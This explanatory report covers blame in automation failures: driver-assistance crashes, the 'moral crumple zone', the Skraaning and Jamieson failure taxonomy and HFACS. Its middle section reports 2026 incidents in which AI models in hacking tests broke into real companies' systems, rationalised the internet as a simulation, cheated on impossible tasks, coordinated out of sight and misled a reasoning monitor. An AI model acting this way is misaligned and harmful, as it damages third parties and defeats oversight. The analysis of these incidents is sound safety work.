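In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018, final version 2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how the public assigns blame when a person and a machine share control. Participants judged hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Some of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. One of the studies compared a machine supervising a human and a human supervising a machine with an ordinary car and a fully automated one.

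In some stories the second driver intervened unnecessarily and caused the death. Participants blamed the second driver more than the main driver, and it made little difference whether the second driver was a human or a machine. In other stories the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both made a mistake. In these stories participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human.

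The experimenters also included cars with two human drivers and cars with two machines. When both drivers in such a car made a mistake, participants blamed them about equally. This suggests that people excuse a machine's mistake more readily than a human's, and that the gap in the mixed cars did not come from one role seeming more responsible than the other.

The Tempe crash closely matches the story in which a machine drives and a human fails to step in. Key Largo fits less well, because McGee was controlling the speed while Autopilot steered. The jury divided the blame in the same direction as participants in the experiments, but this is not evidence of the same bias. McGee was speeding and looking for his phone, which are good reasons to blame him more. The jurors also heard two weeks of evidence, according to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, whereas the participants had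 only short descriptions.

### The moral crumple zone

People in Vasquez's position may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to a failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though that person had only limited control over what the system did.

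The criminal case in Tempe partly fits, because Vasquez was convicted and Uber was never charged. But her control was not very limited, since the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its severity. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether anyone in her position can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. An attentive driver would have had several seconds, so the better question is whether anyone can stay attentive on the 74th trip. If few people can, the job Uber designed limited her control, even though she could reach the brake pedal.

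Much of the NTSB's report is about Uber, so it does not fit Elish's description. But its one-sentence statement of probable cause names the driver first, and NHPR reported her failure to watch the road as the "main cause". Chiou's worry that labels influence who gets blamed applies here, because a reader who sees only the headline finding learns little about Uber.

In the Key Largo case, Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, as Elish would predict. The jury disagreed, and its punitive award made Tesla owe far more than its share of the fault alone would have required. The verdict counts against the claim that the nearest human always shields the company. It does not refute a weaker version, because the jury still assigned McGee two-thirds of the responsibility, and Tesla had to pay in full for its own share only because the people suing were bystanders.

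McGee is also a poor example of someone blamed for a system beyond his control, since he could have lifted his foot and looked up. A better test of Elish's idea would be a crash in which the driver was watching the road and the system left too little time to react.

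## AI models that entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026

The arguments over Tempe and Key Largo were partly about a driver. In 2026, several AI models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests that ran unattended for hours or days. Anyone asking what failed has had to consider the model, the people who set up the test, and the company that trained and ran the model.

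### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measures their hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, although a configuration error had left a connection open. The prompts did not say which systems were off limits. Each case involved a different model:

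- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of programs, and then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system, but stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
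- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. Its reasoning noted that the company was real, and it attacked anyway.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for quitting did not work, and it went on to enter a third party's machine.

Anthropic has given two different accounts of what went wrong. The earlier one, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out on 30 July, before the company had found the Opus 4.6 case. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its test, and alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. Claude had instructions to attack, and its prompt described its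 surroundings incorrectly. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environment, had left the internet connection open.

In September, Anthropic still named the configuration error as the proximate cause and thought that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But it now judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned in two ways. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic argues that a model should behave acceptably even when other safeguards fail, so the open connection does not excuse what the models did.

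### The evidence against the models

Anthropic's researchers showed each output that Mythos 5 had received during its run to a fresh copy of the model, without any context. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly contained that conclusion about 1% of the time.

This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had not been told that there was no internet access. A model that has been told this has some reason to treat a realistic website as part of a simulation.

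Anthropic has better evidence from replays, in which researchers restarted a model partway through its run with one thing changed. They added signs that the internet was real when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its harmful plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from following the original plan, though it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

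Opus 4.7, by contrast, had enough information about what the target was but had not checked whether it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's website (69% of replays before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

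In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the internal research model, its most recent, had stopped on its own. The replays weakened that evidence, because when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Both the model and the set-up were causes, in that changing either one while keeping everything else the same changed the outcome. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates need some caution, since models that treated the exercise as a simulation were right. Changing the set-up mattered just as much. When researchers gave the internal research model a working way to quit without penalty, it quit in every replay soon after losing its target.

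*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an August case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. This kind of behaviour therefore does not require a configuration error.

| Attributed to | What went wrong | According to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Anthropic, in September | Written reasoning, replays with edited evidence, and weak signs from the models' internal activity |
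| Those who set up the test | An open connection, no stated limits on targets, and one broken quit command | Anthropic, in July and September | Review of the prompts, the environment and the test runs |
| The company | Training that left out useful exercises, and pre-release checks that missed the problem | Anthropic, in September | Comparison of versions trained with more and fewer such exercises |

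As background to the last row, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that included impossible tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version, which staff found more usable. The company now says that leaving out those exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. This makes it hard to separate the first row from the third, because a model's dispositions largely result from its developer's choices.

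Anthropic made every attribution in the table, and it has an interest in how the incidents are described. The September account is more credible because it is less flattering than the July one, though it also lets the company report that its newer models do better. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

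### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

METR had already investigated a larger incident at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI was testing agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

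METR reports that many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as specified, and looked for ways to cheat. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but more than 90% of those active on the board at the time took part. They gained nothing, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they expected.

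OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to four patterns of misalignment: cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It puts more emphasis than METR does on agents looking for solutions online. This difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to find out how it will be graded.

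OpenAI also lists its own failures. Its training had reinforced some of the cheating. It had software for monitoring agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also alleges that the attack was foreseeable (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called it "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Other officials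 have made similar criticisms, including Iowa's attorney general, who said that OpenAI "badly managed a security test" (Iowa Attorney General's Office).

| Attributed to | What went wrong | According to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents | Joining an attack that their own reasoning described as out of scope | METR | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| The agents | Four patterns of misalignment | OpenAI | Review of reasoning and actions in training and tests |
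| Those who set up the test | Tasks with no solution | METR and OpenAI | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| The company | Missing monitors, early signs not passed on, and training that reinforced cheating | OpenAI | Its internal timeline, and monitors run on the transcripts afterwards |
| The company | Knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards | California Attorney General's Office | Allegations in a lawsuit; Bonta refers to 80 known incidents |

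These accounts mostly concern different questions, so they are largely compatible. METR cannot confirm or refute California's main claim, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and the investigators could not query the main model involved and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it stands by its conclusions.

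OpenAI's own timeline is the best evidence of foreseeability. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents getting onto the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in the shared software that hosted the board. OpenAI repaired the software and resumed testing, and agents had a new board by 8 July. Someone who knew all this could have predicted another escape from isolation.

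OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were. That explains the decision to resume, but it also implies that the company failed to pass on a warning. Boeing had at least discussed the early autothrottle activations before deciding they were safe. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted hundreds of agents attacking another company, and California's case may depend on how specific a prediction has to be.

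### What a model's reasoning adds

The stuck valve in the Halden simulator left no record of why it stayed open. A model leaves the text it generated before each action, which can help investigators tell whether it lacked information or disregarded it. The autothrottle on flight 1951 had no indication that its height reading was false. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were using a leaked credential to attack an outside company, possibly without authorisation, and then continued. Better information would have helped in the autothrottle's case, but probably not in the agents' case.

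Investigators can get a model's explanation of what it did, and they can also return it to the same moment with one fact changed. They cannot rerun a surviving pilot's decision this way, and although they can repeat a test on a valve, it has no reasons for them to vary. Using both methods, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 responded to a lack of permission and hardly at all to further proof that the company was real.

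A model's written reasoning is still unreliable evidence when taken at face value. Anthropic made this mistake in July, when it relied on Claude's reasoning to report that Claude believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew the claim in September. Its researchers had found, for example, that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the answers were private, compared with 13% otherwise. The reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 50% of the model's actions without access to the reasoning but only about 1% with it. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

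Replays also have weaknesses, because the edited evidence is artificial and a model restarted halfway through a harmful run may simply continue the pattern. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its task's limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove a model's behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. In practice, this inquiry leads back to the developer, as it did with the training exercises that Anthropic left out, although the word "motives" may suggest that it ends with the model.

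### "It did as instructed"

In July, Anthropic argued that attacking an external system was in line with the task it had set. This is a reasonable defence of the models' first steps, since they were told to find the flag and given no limits on where to look. The defence weakens as the runs go on, because an instruction to attack a fictional company does not cover a real one with a similar name. Anthropic conceded that a human participant who went to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

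The defence is much weaker for OpenAI's agents. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. Some agents refused for this reason, and one called the activity "clearly unethical."

Part of this dispute is about specifications. The autothrottle followed an inadequate one, and nobody expected it to notice the gap. Developers do expect a language model to fill gaps in its instructions sensibly, and much of its usefulness depends on this. An incomplete prompt therefore excuses Claude less than an incomplete specification excuses an autothrottle, though the people who wrote the prompt should still have stated the limits.

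None of this gives the companies a defence. The company running each test was responsible for the model's instructions and had also trained the model, so it is responsible whether or not the model followed them. Bonta made a similar point when he said, as Wells reports, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." But OpenAI's list of misalignment patterns need not be an attempt to shift blame. If the list is read as a causal claim, engineers can use it to work out what to change in training, which they would need to know however the lawsuit ends.

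## The Skraaning and Jamieson taxonomy: its categories, its critics and its uses

Skraaning and Jamieson drew up their taxonomy for researchers who create failures on purpose to see how people cope with them, not for investigators, courts or AI companies, which have to explain failures that have already happened. Many of the objections come from readers who wanted it to do something else, such as guide designers or explain accidents, but some of these objections also matter for experiments.

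### Failures for experiments

In a typical laboratory study, participants work with an aid that is usually right and occasionally wrong. Loft, a psychologist who studies how people work with automation, describes doing this in his own research, where some experiments use a simulated air traffic aid that fails to detect that two aircraft will pass too close together. Participants can see nothing that explains the miss. Researchers usually fix the number of failures in advance and randomise their timing, so participants can learn how often the aid fails but not when to expect it. In aviation and defence work, by contrast, Loft has seen operators learn the conditions in which the automation performs poorly and predict when they will have to step in.

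Skraaning and Jamieson wanted experimenters to use failures more like those in real plants and aircraft. They looked for a description of automation failure broad enough to cover what operators experience in complex work, but specific enough for researchers to agree on what an experiment was testing. They were reluctant to turn this description into a taxonomy, but did so because the journal's reviewers and an editor encouraged them.

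The taxonomy sorts failure mechanisms, which are recognisable ways that components, software or people work badly, alone or together. Skraaning and Jamieson distinguish a mechanism from its trigger and from its effect on the operator. On the invented flight with the iced airspeed tube, the ice was the trigger. The mechanism was that a sensor passed a false reading to an autopilot, which acted on it, and the pilot's late reaction was an effect.

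Skraaning and Jamieson grouped failure mechanisms by shared characteristics, as biologists traditionally group animals. Biologists put whales with bats because their bodies work in similar ways, even though whales live among sharks. In the same way, two mechanisms can belong to different categories even if an operator could not tell them apart.

The article's aviation cases are the 737 MAX crashes, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 and Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 that pitched down suddenly off Western Australia in 2008. On the Qantas flight, van Paassen and colleagues explain, the aircraft's electronics mislabelled some data, which corrupted the angle-of-attack readings. The false values were so brief that they got past the software's checks. In all three cases, automation acted on bad data from elsewhere in the aircraft.

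### Three categories and a separate group

Elementary automation failures are isolated losses of an automated function, for instance through a programming error, broken hardware or a loss of power. Skraaning and Jamieson put Midwest Express flight 490 in this category because ice in an instrument deprived the crew of a reliable airspeed reading. Yet they list faulty sensors in general under systemic failures. The two classifications can be reconciled if a sensor fault is elementary when it only deprives the crew of a reading, and systemic when other automation acts on the faulty reading. The same ice could then belong in either category, depending on whether other automation used the reading.

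Systemic automation failures arise from interactions among sensors, equipment, logic and automated functions. Sometimes automation works as intended but outside its design basis, the conditions its designers planned for. Skraaning and Jamieson give flight 1951 and Asiana Airlines flight 214 as examples. In other cases, automation masks a problem from the crew. On Air Transat flight 236, an automatic system masked a component failure. On Aeroflot Nord flight 821, the automation compensated for unusual control conditions until it disengaged, leaving the crew to deal with them.

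The stuck valve in the Halden simulator also fits this category, because the procedure system was sound but could not continue until the valve closed. This supports Skraaning and Jamieson in their dispute with Wickens and colleagues over that experiment. But the aviation cases would justify the category even without the valve.

Human-automation interaction breakdowns come from how the automation is designed to work with its operator. Examples are hidden modes, misleading advice and a poor division of authority between person and machine. Flight 1951 also belongs here, because the autothrottle entered a mode the crew did not expect. The 737 MAX crashes also fit two categories, since the bad sensor data suggests a systemic failure and the power MCAS had over the stabiliser suggests an interaction breakdown. Listing an accident twice is consistent because it can have several mechanisms.

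Skraaning and Jamieson have a separate group for human and organisational slips and misconceptions, which they do not count as problems caused by automation. They put Eastern Air Lines flight 401 in this group because the crew accidentally switched off an automatic function. Kenya Airways flight 507, on which an automatic system was not engaged, led them to extend the group to cases where someone forgets to switch automation on. The group also includes organisational problems such as inadequate training and excessive workload.

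Most of these examples come from *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, in which Mumaw uses them to argue for better displays. One of them, the crash of Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501, shows how much a classification can depend on who describes the accident. Skraaning and Jamieson first attributed the crash to a misconception on the pilots' part. After reading Mumaw's account, they suggested that it might instead involve a partial loss of automated functions, which would make it an elementary failure, but they did not rule out their first reading. The crash could therefore move from a category about people to one about machines without any new discovery about the flight.

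### What the revision added and what it cost

In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson revised the taxonomy, mainly by adding or widening mechanisms. Loss of power, for example, can now include loss of hydraulic or pneumatic power. Four commentaries pointed out that designers sometimes fail to foresee a situation, and Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that the taxonomy should have included this mechanism from the start.

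Roth contributed two mechanisms from the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which she calls race and corner conditions. In engineering, a race condition means that the outcome depends on which of several events happens first, and a corner condition is an unusual combination of extremes. Roth uses them to explain why similar plants had different outcomes after the same disaster. The idea of a race condition is useful to someone designing a simulator scenario, because changing the order of two faults may change the result.

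The additions made the taxonomy harder to use. Each mechanism's description became more complicated as it covered more variants. Naming organisational causes drew attention away from the mechanisms, and details from one industry did not always apply to another. For example, "a faulty sensor misleads the automation" could inspire a scenario for a car or a reactor, but the more precise "snow on a camera makes a car miss the lane markings" is of little help to someone who studies reactors. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that further detail could defeat the taxonomy's original purpose.

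Skraaning and Jamieson describe their taxonomy as illustrative and do not claim it is complete. This is acceptable for a source of ideas, because an experimenter can use the mechanisms it lists without knowing the others. It is a bigger problem for anyone counting accidents, who needs a category for every case.

### Where the categories overlap

Loft praised the taxonomy as innovative but had trouble telling some categories apart. An elementary failure can make an aid give inaccurate output, and an interaction breakdown can consist of an unreliable aid misleading its operator, so the operator gets bad advice in both cases. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that they did not group mechanisms by their effects. In an elementary failure the automation loses some of its function, whereas a breakdown is a weakness in how the designers planned the interaction. For example, a bug that makes a program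 miscalculate would be an elementary failure, while a program that calculates as intended but presents its guesses as certainties would be an interaction breakdown.

Loft also asks how hidden faults in the automation's logic, which count as systemic, differ from hidden modes, which count as interaction breakdowns. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that designers typically include hidden modes on purpose, however unwisely, but do not intend faults in the logic. The distinction is clear, but it makes the category depend on designers' intentions, which operators cannot see and investigators may never establish. On flight 1951, a coder could defend either label, because Boeing intended the autothrottle to have a landing mode but did not intend it to start at 2,000 feet.

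Experimenters create the failure themselves, so they know whether they have added a bug or a hidden mode. This overlap therefore matters less for the taxonomy's original purpose than for sorting accident reports.

Two commentaries on driving automation show that the overlap affects practice. Roberts describes a car that can't read the lane lines in bad weather and alerts the driver to take over. She classifies failures that result from a known limitation and come with a warning as elementary, and reserves the systemic category for malfunctions that give the driver no warning. Kanaan and Donmez, however, classify weather-related sensor failures as systemic. Roberts's rule is useful for deciding how to help drivers, but it classifies failures partly by what the driver notices, which Skraaning and Jamieson had tried to avoid. They nevertheless welcomed both commentaries as applications of their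 taxonomy.

Some failures in Loft's field do not fit any of the taxonomy's categories well. In experiments with uncrewed vehicles, the automation's advice may become wrong because a commander has changed the plan or a road is blocked, even though the sensors are not faulty and the automation works as intended. "Outside its design basis" may be the nearest mechanism, but it fits poorly if the designers expected such changes and relied on the operator to handle them.

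### Causes, effects and operators' responses

Endsley argues that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects. She points out that it lists switching automation off by accident as a human slip, although a badly designed control may be the cause. An operator may also misunderstand how the automation works because of poor training, which Skraaning and Jamieson list as a slip, or because the automation is too complex, which they list as an interaction breakdown. She would rather show how events lead to accidents and which barriers, such as training and display design, could stop them.

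Skraaning and Jamieson reply that a taxonomy classifies things and need not show how one leads to another. They also distrust simple chains of cause and effect for the kinds of accident they study. This is a fair defence of leaving out causal links between categories, but it is less convincing for the human and organisational group, where many entries name causes, such as inadequate training. Endsley is partly right by Skraaning and Jamieson's own standard, because they had said that a mechanism should not be confused with its root cause, and they admit that naming causes in this group draws attention away from the mechanisms.

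Her other objection, which is more serious for an experimental tool, is that there is no evidence that people respond differently to the 13 kinds of failure she counts in the taxonomy. She found only some of these kinds in Gawron's review of 26 aviation accidents and incidents, and no clear difference in what followed them. If operators respond the same way to an elementary failure and a systemic one, experimenters gain little from testing both.

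Pritchett, who studies safety in operations such as commercial air transport, gives a reason to expect similar responses. When automation fails, the crew must first regain control of the aircraft, often by disengaging the automation and flying by hand. They can work out the cause later or leave it to the maintenance staff.

Several of the accidents suggest that the mechanism sometimes matters. On flight 302, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser badly out of position. The Aeroflot Nord crew had to deal with the unusual control conditions because the automation was no longer compensating for them. If automation hides a failed component, the crew first has to realise that something is wrong. These are individual cases, so they cannot show that all 13 distinctions are useful. Most of what matters to an operator might be whether the failure is visible and whether switching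 the automation off leaves a system that a person can control.

Skraaning and Jamieson concede that the evidence Endsley wants does not exist yet.

### An operator who does not know the automation

Skraaning and Jamieson's original taxonomy puts operators who are "unfamiliar with the automation due to inadequate training" with the human and organisational slips. This entry is one of the hardest to place, and Chiou uses it to question the whole arrangement. Chiou points out that a poor interface may have prevented the operators from learning on the job. The need for so much training may itself result from the design process, if nobody studied the mental work the job would require.

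The table compares how the critics would treat this operator. The entry for van Paassen and colleagues is inferred from their definitions, since they do not discuss the case.

| Reading | How to classify the unfamiliar operator | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and Jamieson, original version | A human or organisational slip, outside the problems that automation causes | Training |
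| Chiou | Both a slip and an interaction breakdown | Training, the interface and the design process |
| Endsley | An effect, which could have more than one cause | Whichever cause applies, with training as one barrier |
| Loft | Not a failure, but a condition that changes how people respond to one | Training and safety culture |
| Cooke | Possibly a result of the automation's own features | The design, and training that keeps up with it |
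| Van Paassen and colleagues | A coordination failure, if the automation is hard to observe or understand | The information available to the operator |

The 737 MAX is a good test of these readings. The original entry applies to pilots who had never heard of MCAS, but it would be odd to call their ignorance a slip. As Cooke argues, it resulted at least partly from how Boeing introduced the automation. She also cites the name of Tesla's Autopilot, and software updates that outpace training, as ways a product can mislead its users.

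George McGee's case is harder to classify. He thought his Tesla would brake for a parked car, but "inadequate training" suggests that an employer should have trained him. Kanaan, Donmez and Roberts note that drivers, unlike control-room operators, often have no training in their automation. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that this might be a reason to rename the group.

Chiou's worry about blame applies here too, because someone who reads "slip" may look for a careless operator, whatever the taxonomy's purpose. Skraaning and Jamieson responded by rewording some entries and said they attribute all such problems to external factors, though they would not excuse reckless behaviour. They also corrected Endsley, who had written that every entry in this group describes the operator as performing improperly. Most name conditions such as poor usability, fatigue or the way an organisation divides up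 tasks.

They are right about the entries, but summaries of results often include only the headings. If a safety report listed 40% of incidents as "human and organisational slips", readers would not see that many of those incidents involved poor training or badly designed controls. Changing the heading would probably prevent more unfair blame than rewording the entries below it.

Skraaning and Jamieson keep the group separate for practical reasons. If automation failure included every bad outcome involving people and machines, researchers could no longer tell from the term what an experiment was about. An experimenter can also make a sensor fail on cue, but organisational conditions such as ten years of weak management are difficult to recreate, even in a realistic simulator. These reasons justify leaving such conditions out of an experiment, but they do not show that the operator's unfamiliarity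 was unrelated to the automation.

### Van Paassen's four classes

Van Paassen and colleagues offer designers a classification based on Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill, rules and knowledge in human behaviour. People use skill for practised actions such as steering, follow rules in familiar situations, and reason from knowledge in unfamiliar ones. An autopilot's continuous control of an aircraft resembles skilled human behaviour. MCAS followed a rule, moving the stabiliser whenever its preset conditions were met.

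A person watching the same data could have used knowledge to avoid the mistake. The sensor indicated a stall from the start of the flight, but the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally, so the sensor was probably wrong. Van Paassen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that automation could not yet reason like this, and left the knowledge level to humans. That part of the scheme now needs updating, because the AI models in the 2026 security incidents did reason about whether their surroundings were real, though often badly.

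| Class | What goes wrong | Example | Nearest match in Skraaning and Jamieson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A sensor, actuator, data link or power supply fails | Qantas flight 72, in combination with a design error | Elementary failures, plus faulty sensors |
| Design-induced | The automation works as programmed but no longer supports the operator | A cockpit door that opened when a 737 MAX lost cabin pressure, and blocked a lavatory door | Systemic failures, such as working outside the design basis |
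| Coordination | The operator cannot properly observe, understand or control the automation | A car that brakes for no good reason | Interaction breakdowns |
| Systemic | Several automated functions interfere with one another or share bad data | Flight 1951 and the 737 MAX crashes | Systemic failures and interaction breakdowns |

The two schemes use the word "systemic" differently, which could easily confuse someone comparing studies. Loft cites Qantas flight 72 as an example of a systemic failure in Skraaning and Jamieson's sense, while van Paassen and colleagues discuss it under basic failures. They agree about the mislabelled data but classify the failure differently because van Paassen and colleagues' basic failures include faults in the data that automation receives, which Skraaning and Jamieson's elementary failures generally do not.

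Skraaning and Jamieson find the four classes intuitive but doubt that they follow from Rasmussen's levels. Basic failures correspond to the skill level and design-induced failures to the rule level, but it is less clear where the other two belong. This weakens the theory behind the scheme more than its practical value. A designer could still go through the classes, asking whether a part might break, whether the software might meet an unforeseen situation, whether the operator could follow what the software was doing, and whether it might clash with other functions. Van Paassen and colleagues expect this to help designers but do not report a trial.

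### Overlapping labels

Chiou suggests keeping Skraaning and Jamieson's categories but using them as labels that can overlap, instead of columns that appear mutually exclusive. An operator's unfamiliarity could then be labeled as both a training problem and an interface problem. Her main reason is that this would bring together the people responsible for each part of the problem. With a single label, the case might go to the training department and never reach the interface designers. Several labels would also show how much work it takes to fix a problem that spans different parts of a system.

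Allowing labels to overlap would make some arguments unnecessary, such as whether the landing mode on flight 1951 was a hidden mode or a fault in the logic. But coders would still have to decide when a second label was justified. Nearly every serious accident involves some weakness in training, design and organisation, so generous coders could give most accidents every label, which would do little to distinguish one accident from another. Coders might instead add a label only if they can name a specific change that it suggests. In the case of the unfamiliar operator, they would add "interaction breakdown" only if they could identify at least one feature of the display that made the automation harder to learn.

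### Benefits so far

Kanaan and Donmez have shown most clearly that the taxonomy is useful. They reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and used the taxonomy to classify 93 failure events. They labelled 82 events as interaction breakdowns, all involving unexpected or hidden modes, 22 as elementary failures and only two as systemic failures. These counts add up to 106, so some events must have had more than one label. Skraaning and Jamieson give the shares of the two larger groups as 88% and 20%, but 22 out of 93 is 24%.

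The result supports Skraaning and Jamieson's complaint that experiments lack variety, but contradicts their suggestion that experimenters relied almost exclusively on sudden, unexplained losses of function. In driving research, hidden modes were far more common. The taxonomy is useful because it can produce results they did not expect.

However, the size of the gap depends on how the studies are coded. In many driving experiments, the car asks the driver to take over. A coder who saw this as automation reaching the limit of its design basis could call it a systemic failure, and the count of systemic failures might then rise considerably from two. The finding that many studies used similar takeover scenarios is more secure, because it does not depend on how those scenarios are classified. Another group of researchers had already criticised this lack of variety in 2021.

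Kanaan and Donmez suggest several reasons for this lack of variety. Researchers may have to guess how new technology will fail, or may lack the money for realistic scenarios. They may also choose familiar failures for convenience, or because their research question requires nothing else. In that last case the lack of variety is not a flaw in the individual study, though it still limits what the field can conclude.

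Roth's commentary, which draws on her work on Fukushima, added mechanisms that other researchers can now use, so the taxonomy succeeded as a prompt for collecting them. But she did not need its categories to analyse the accident, and she writes that exactly how her examples relate to the taxonomy is "not clear-cut and perhaps not of highest importance".

Smith and Spencer show that a taxonomy can help people invent test scenarios, although they used their own rather than Skraaning and Jamieson's. To test autonomous aviation systems, they listed factors that contribute to automation failures and turned the list into questions for experts. The experts' answers became unusual scenarios for a realistic simulator. Skraaning and Jamieson report that the two taxonomies overlap substantially although the teams worked independently, which is some evidence that both reflect real patterns. Smith and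 Spencer also found mechanisms in Skraaning and Jamieson's list that might improve their questions, but this is still a proposal.

### Proposed uses and the evidence they need

Using the taxonomy in nuclear regulation is also still a proposal. Xing and Hughes Green consider whether regulators could use validated taxonomies of automation failure to evaluate designs. The need for such evaluations is likely to grow. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues expect new nuclear plants to be highly automated, which will change operators' jobs and the information they need. Validation is a demanding condition, though, because a regulator who used the taxonomy to approve or reject a design would need different reviewers to reach similar results, and evidence that the categories are related to safety.

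Someone looking for ideas for an experiment needs much less from a taxonomy. An experimenter who finds a promising mechanism in the wrong category can still run the experiment. Chiou's proposal for a shared collection of known problems falls in between. Testers could tolerate some misplaced entries, but only if they could still find them, which is another reason to allow several labels.

Skraaning and Jamieson are also encouraged that none of the fifteen commentaries defended the failures that experimenters usually use, a silence they call conspicuous. This is weak evidence, since people content with current practice had little reason to write a commentary. Explicit statements from researchers such as Loft, who says his own studies have the problem, are stronger evidence.

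Clear uses of the taxonomy since 2024 are hard to find. The most important test may come from Halden, where Skraaning and colleagues have been studying how nuclear operators respond to systemic automation failures. They plan to establish whether operators struggle with such failures in a realistic simulator before looking for remedies. They would also have to compare systemic failures with elementary ones of similar severity to answer Endsley. If crews handled both equally well, the distinction would matter much less for training, although engineers might still use it to look for faults.

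The timing of failures will matter as well as their type. Loft points out that people tend to miss the first failure of an automated system and detect later ones more easily, but most experiments include several failures in one session. Endsley's objection about the stuck valve would therefore apply even to a realistic systemic failure if it were repeated.

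## HFACS: how far trained coders agree on the causes of accidents

Regulators would need a taxonomy that people apply consistently. Researchers have measured this consistency more often for the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) than for most other accident taxonomies. HFACS is unrelated to Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy, but these measurements give some idea of how much agreement is realistic.

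Two human factors researchers, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, developed HFACS from James Reason's theory of how organisations contribute to human error. Researchers have applied it to military, commercial and private flying. It has 19 categories on four levels:

- unsafe acts, such as a pilot skipping a checklist item;
- preconditions for unsafe acts, such as tiredness, poor communication or bad weather;
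- unsafe supervision, such as a manager leaving a known problem uncorrected;
- organisational influences, such as tight budgets or poor procedures.

HFACS classifies human and organisational causes. It treats equipment mainly as a condition that affects people, in a single category called "technological environment". The altimeter, the autothrottle and the RETARD display on flight 1951 would probably all go in that category. Studies of HFACS are therefore only indirect evidence about whether people can agree on automation failures.

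### Measuring agreement with kappa

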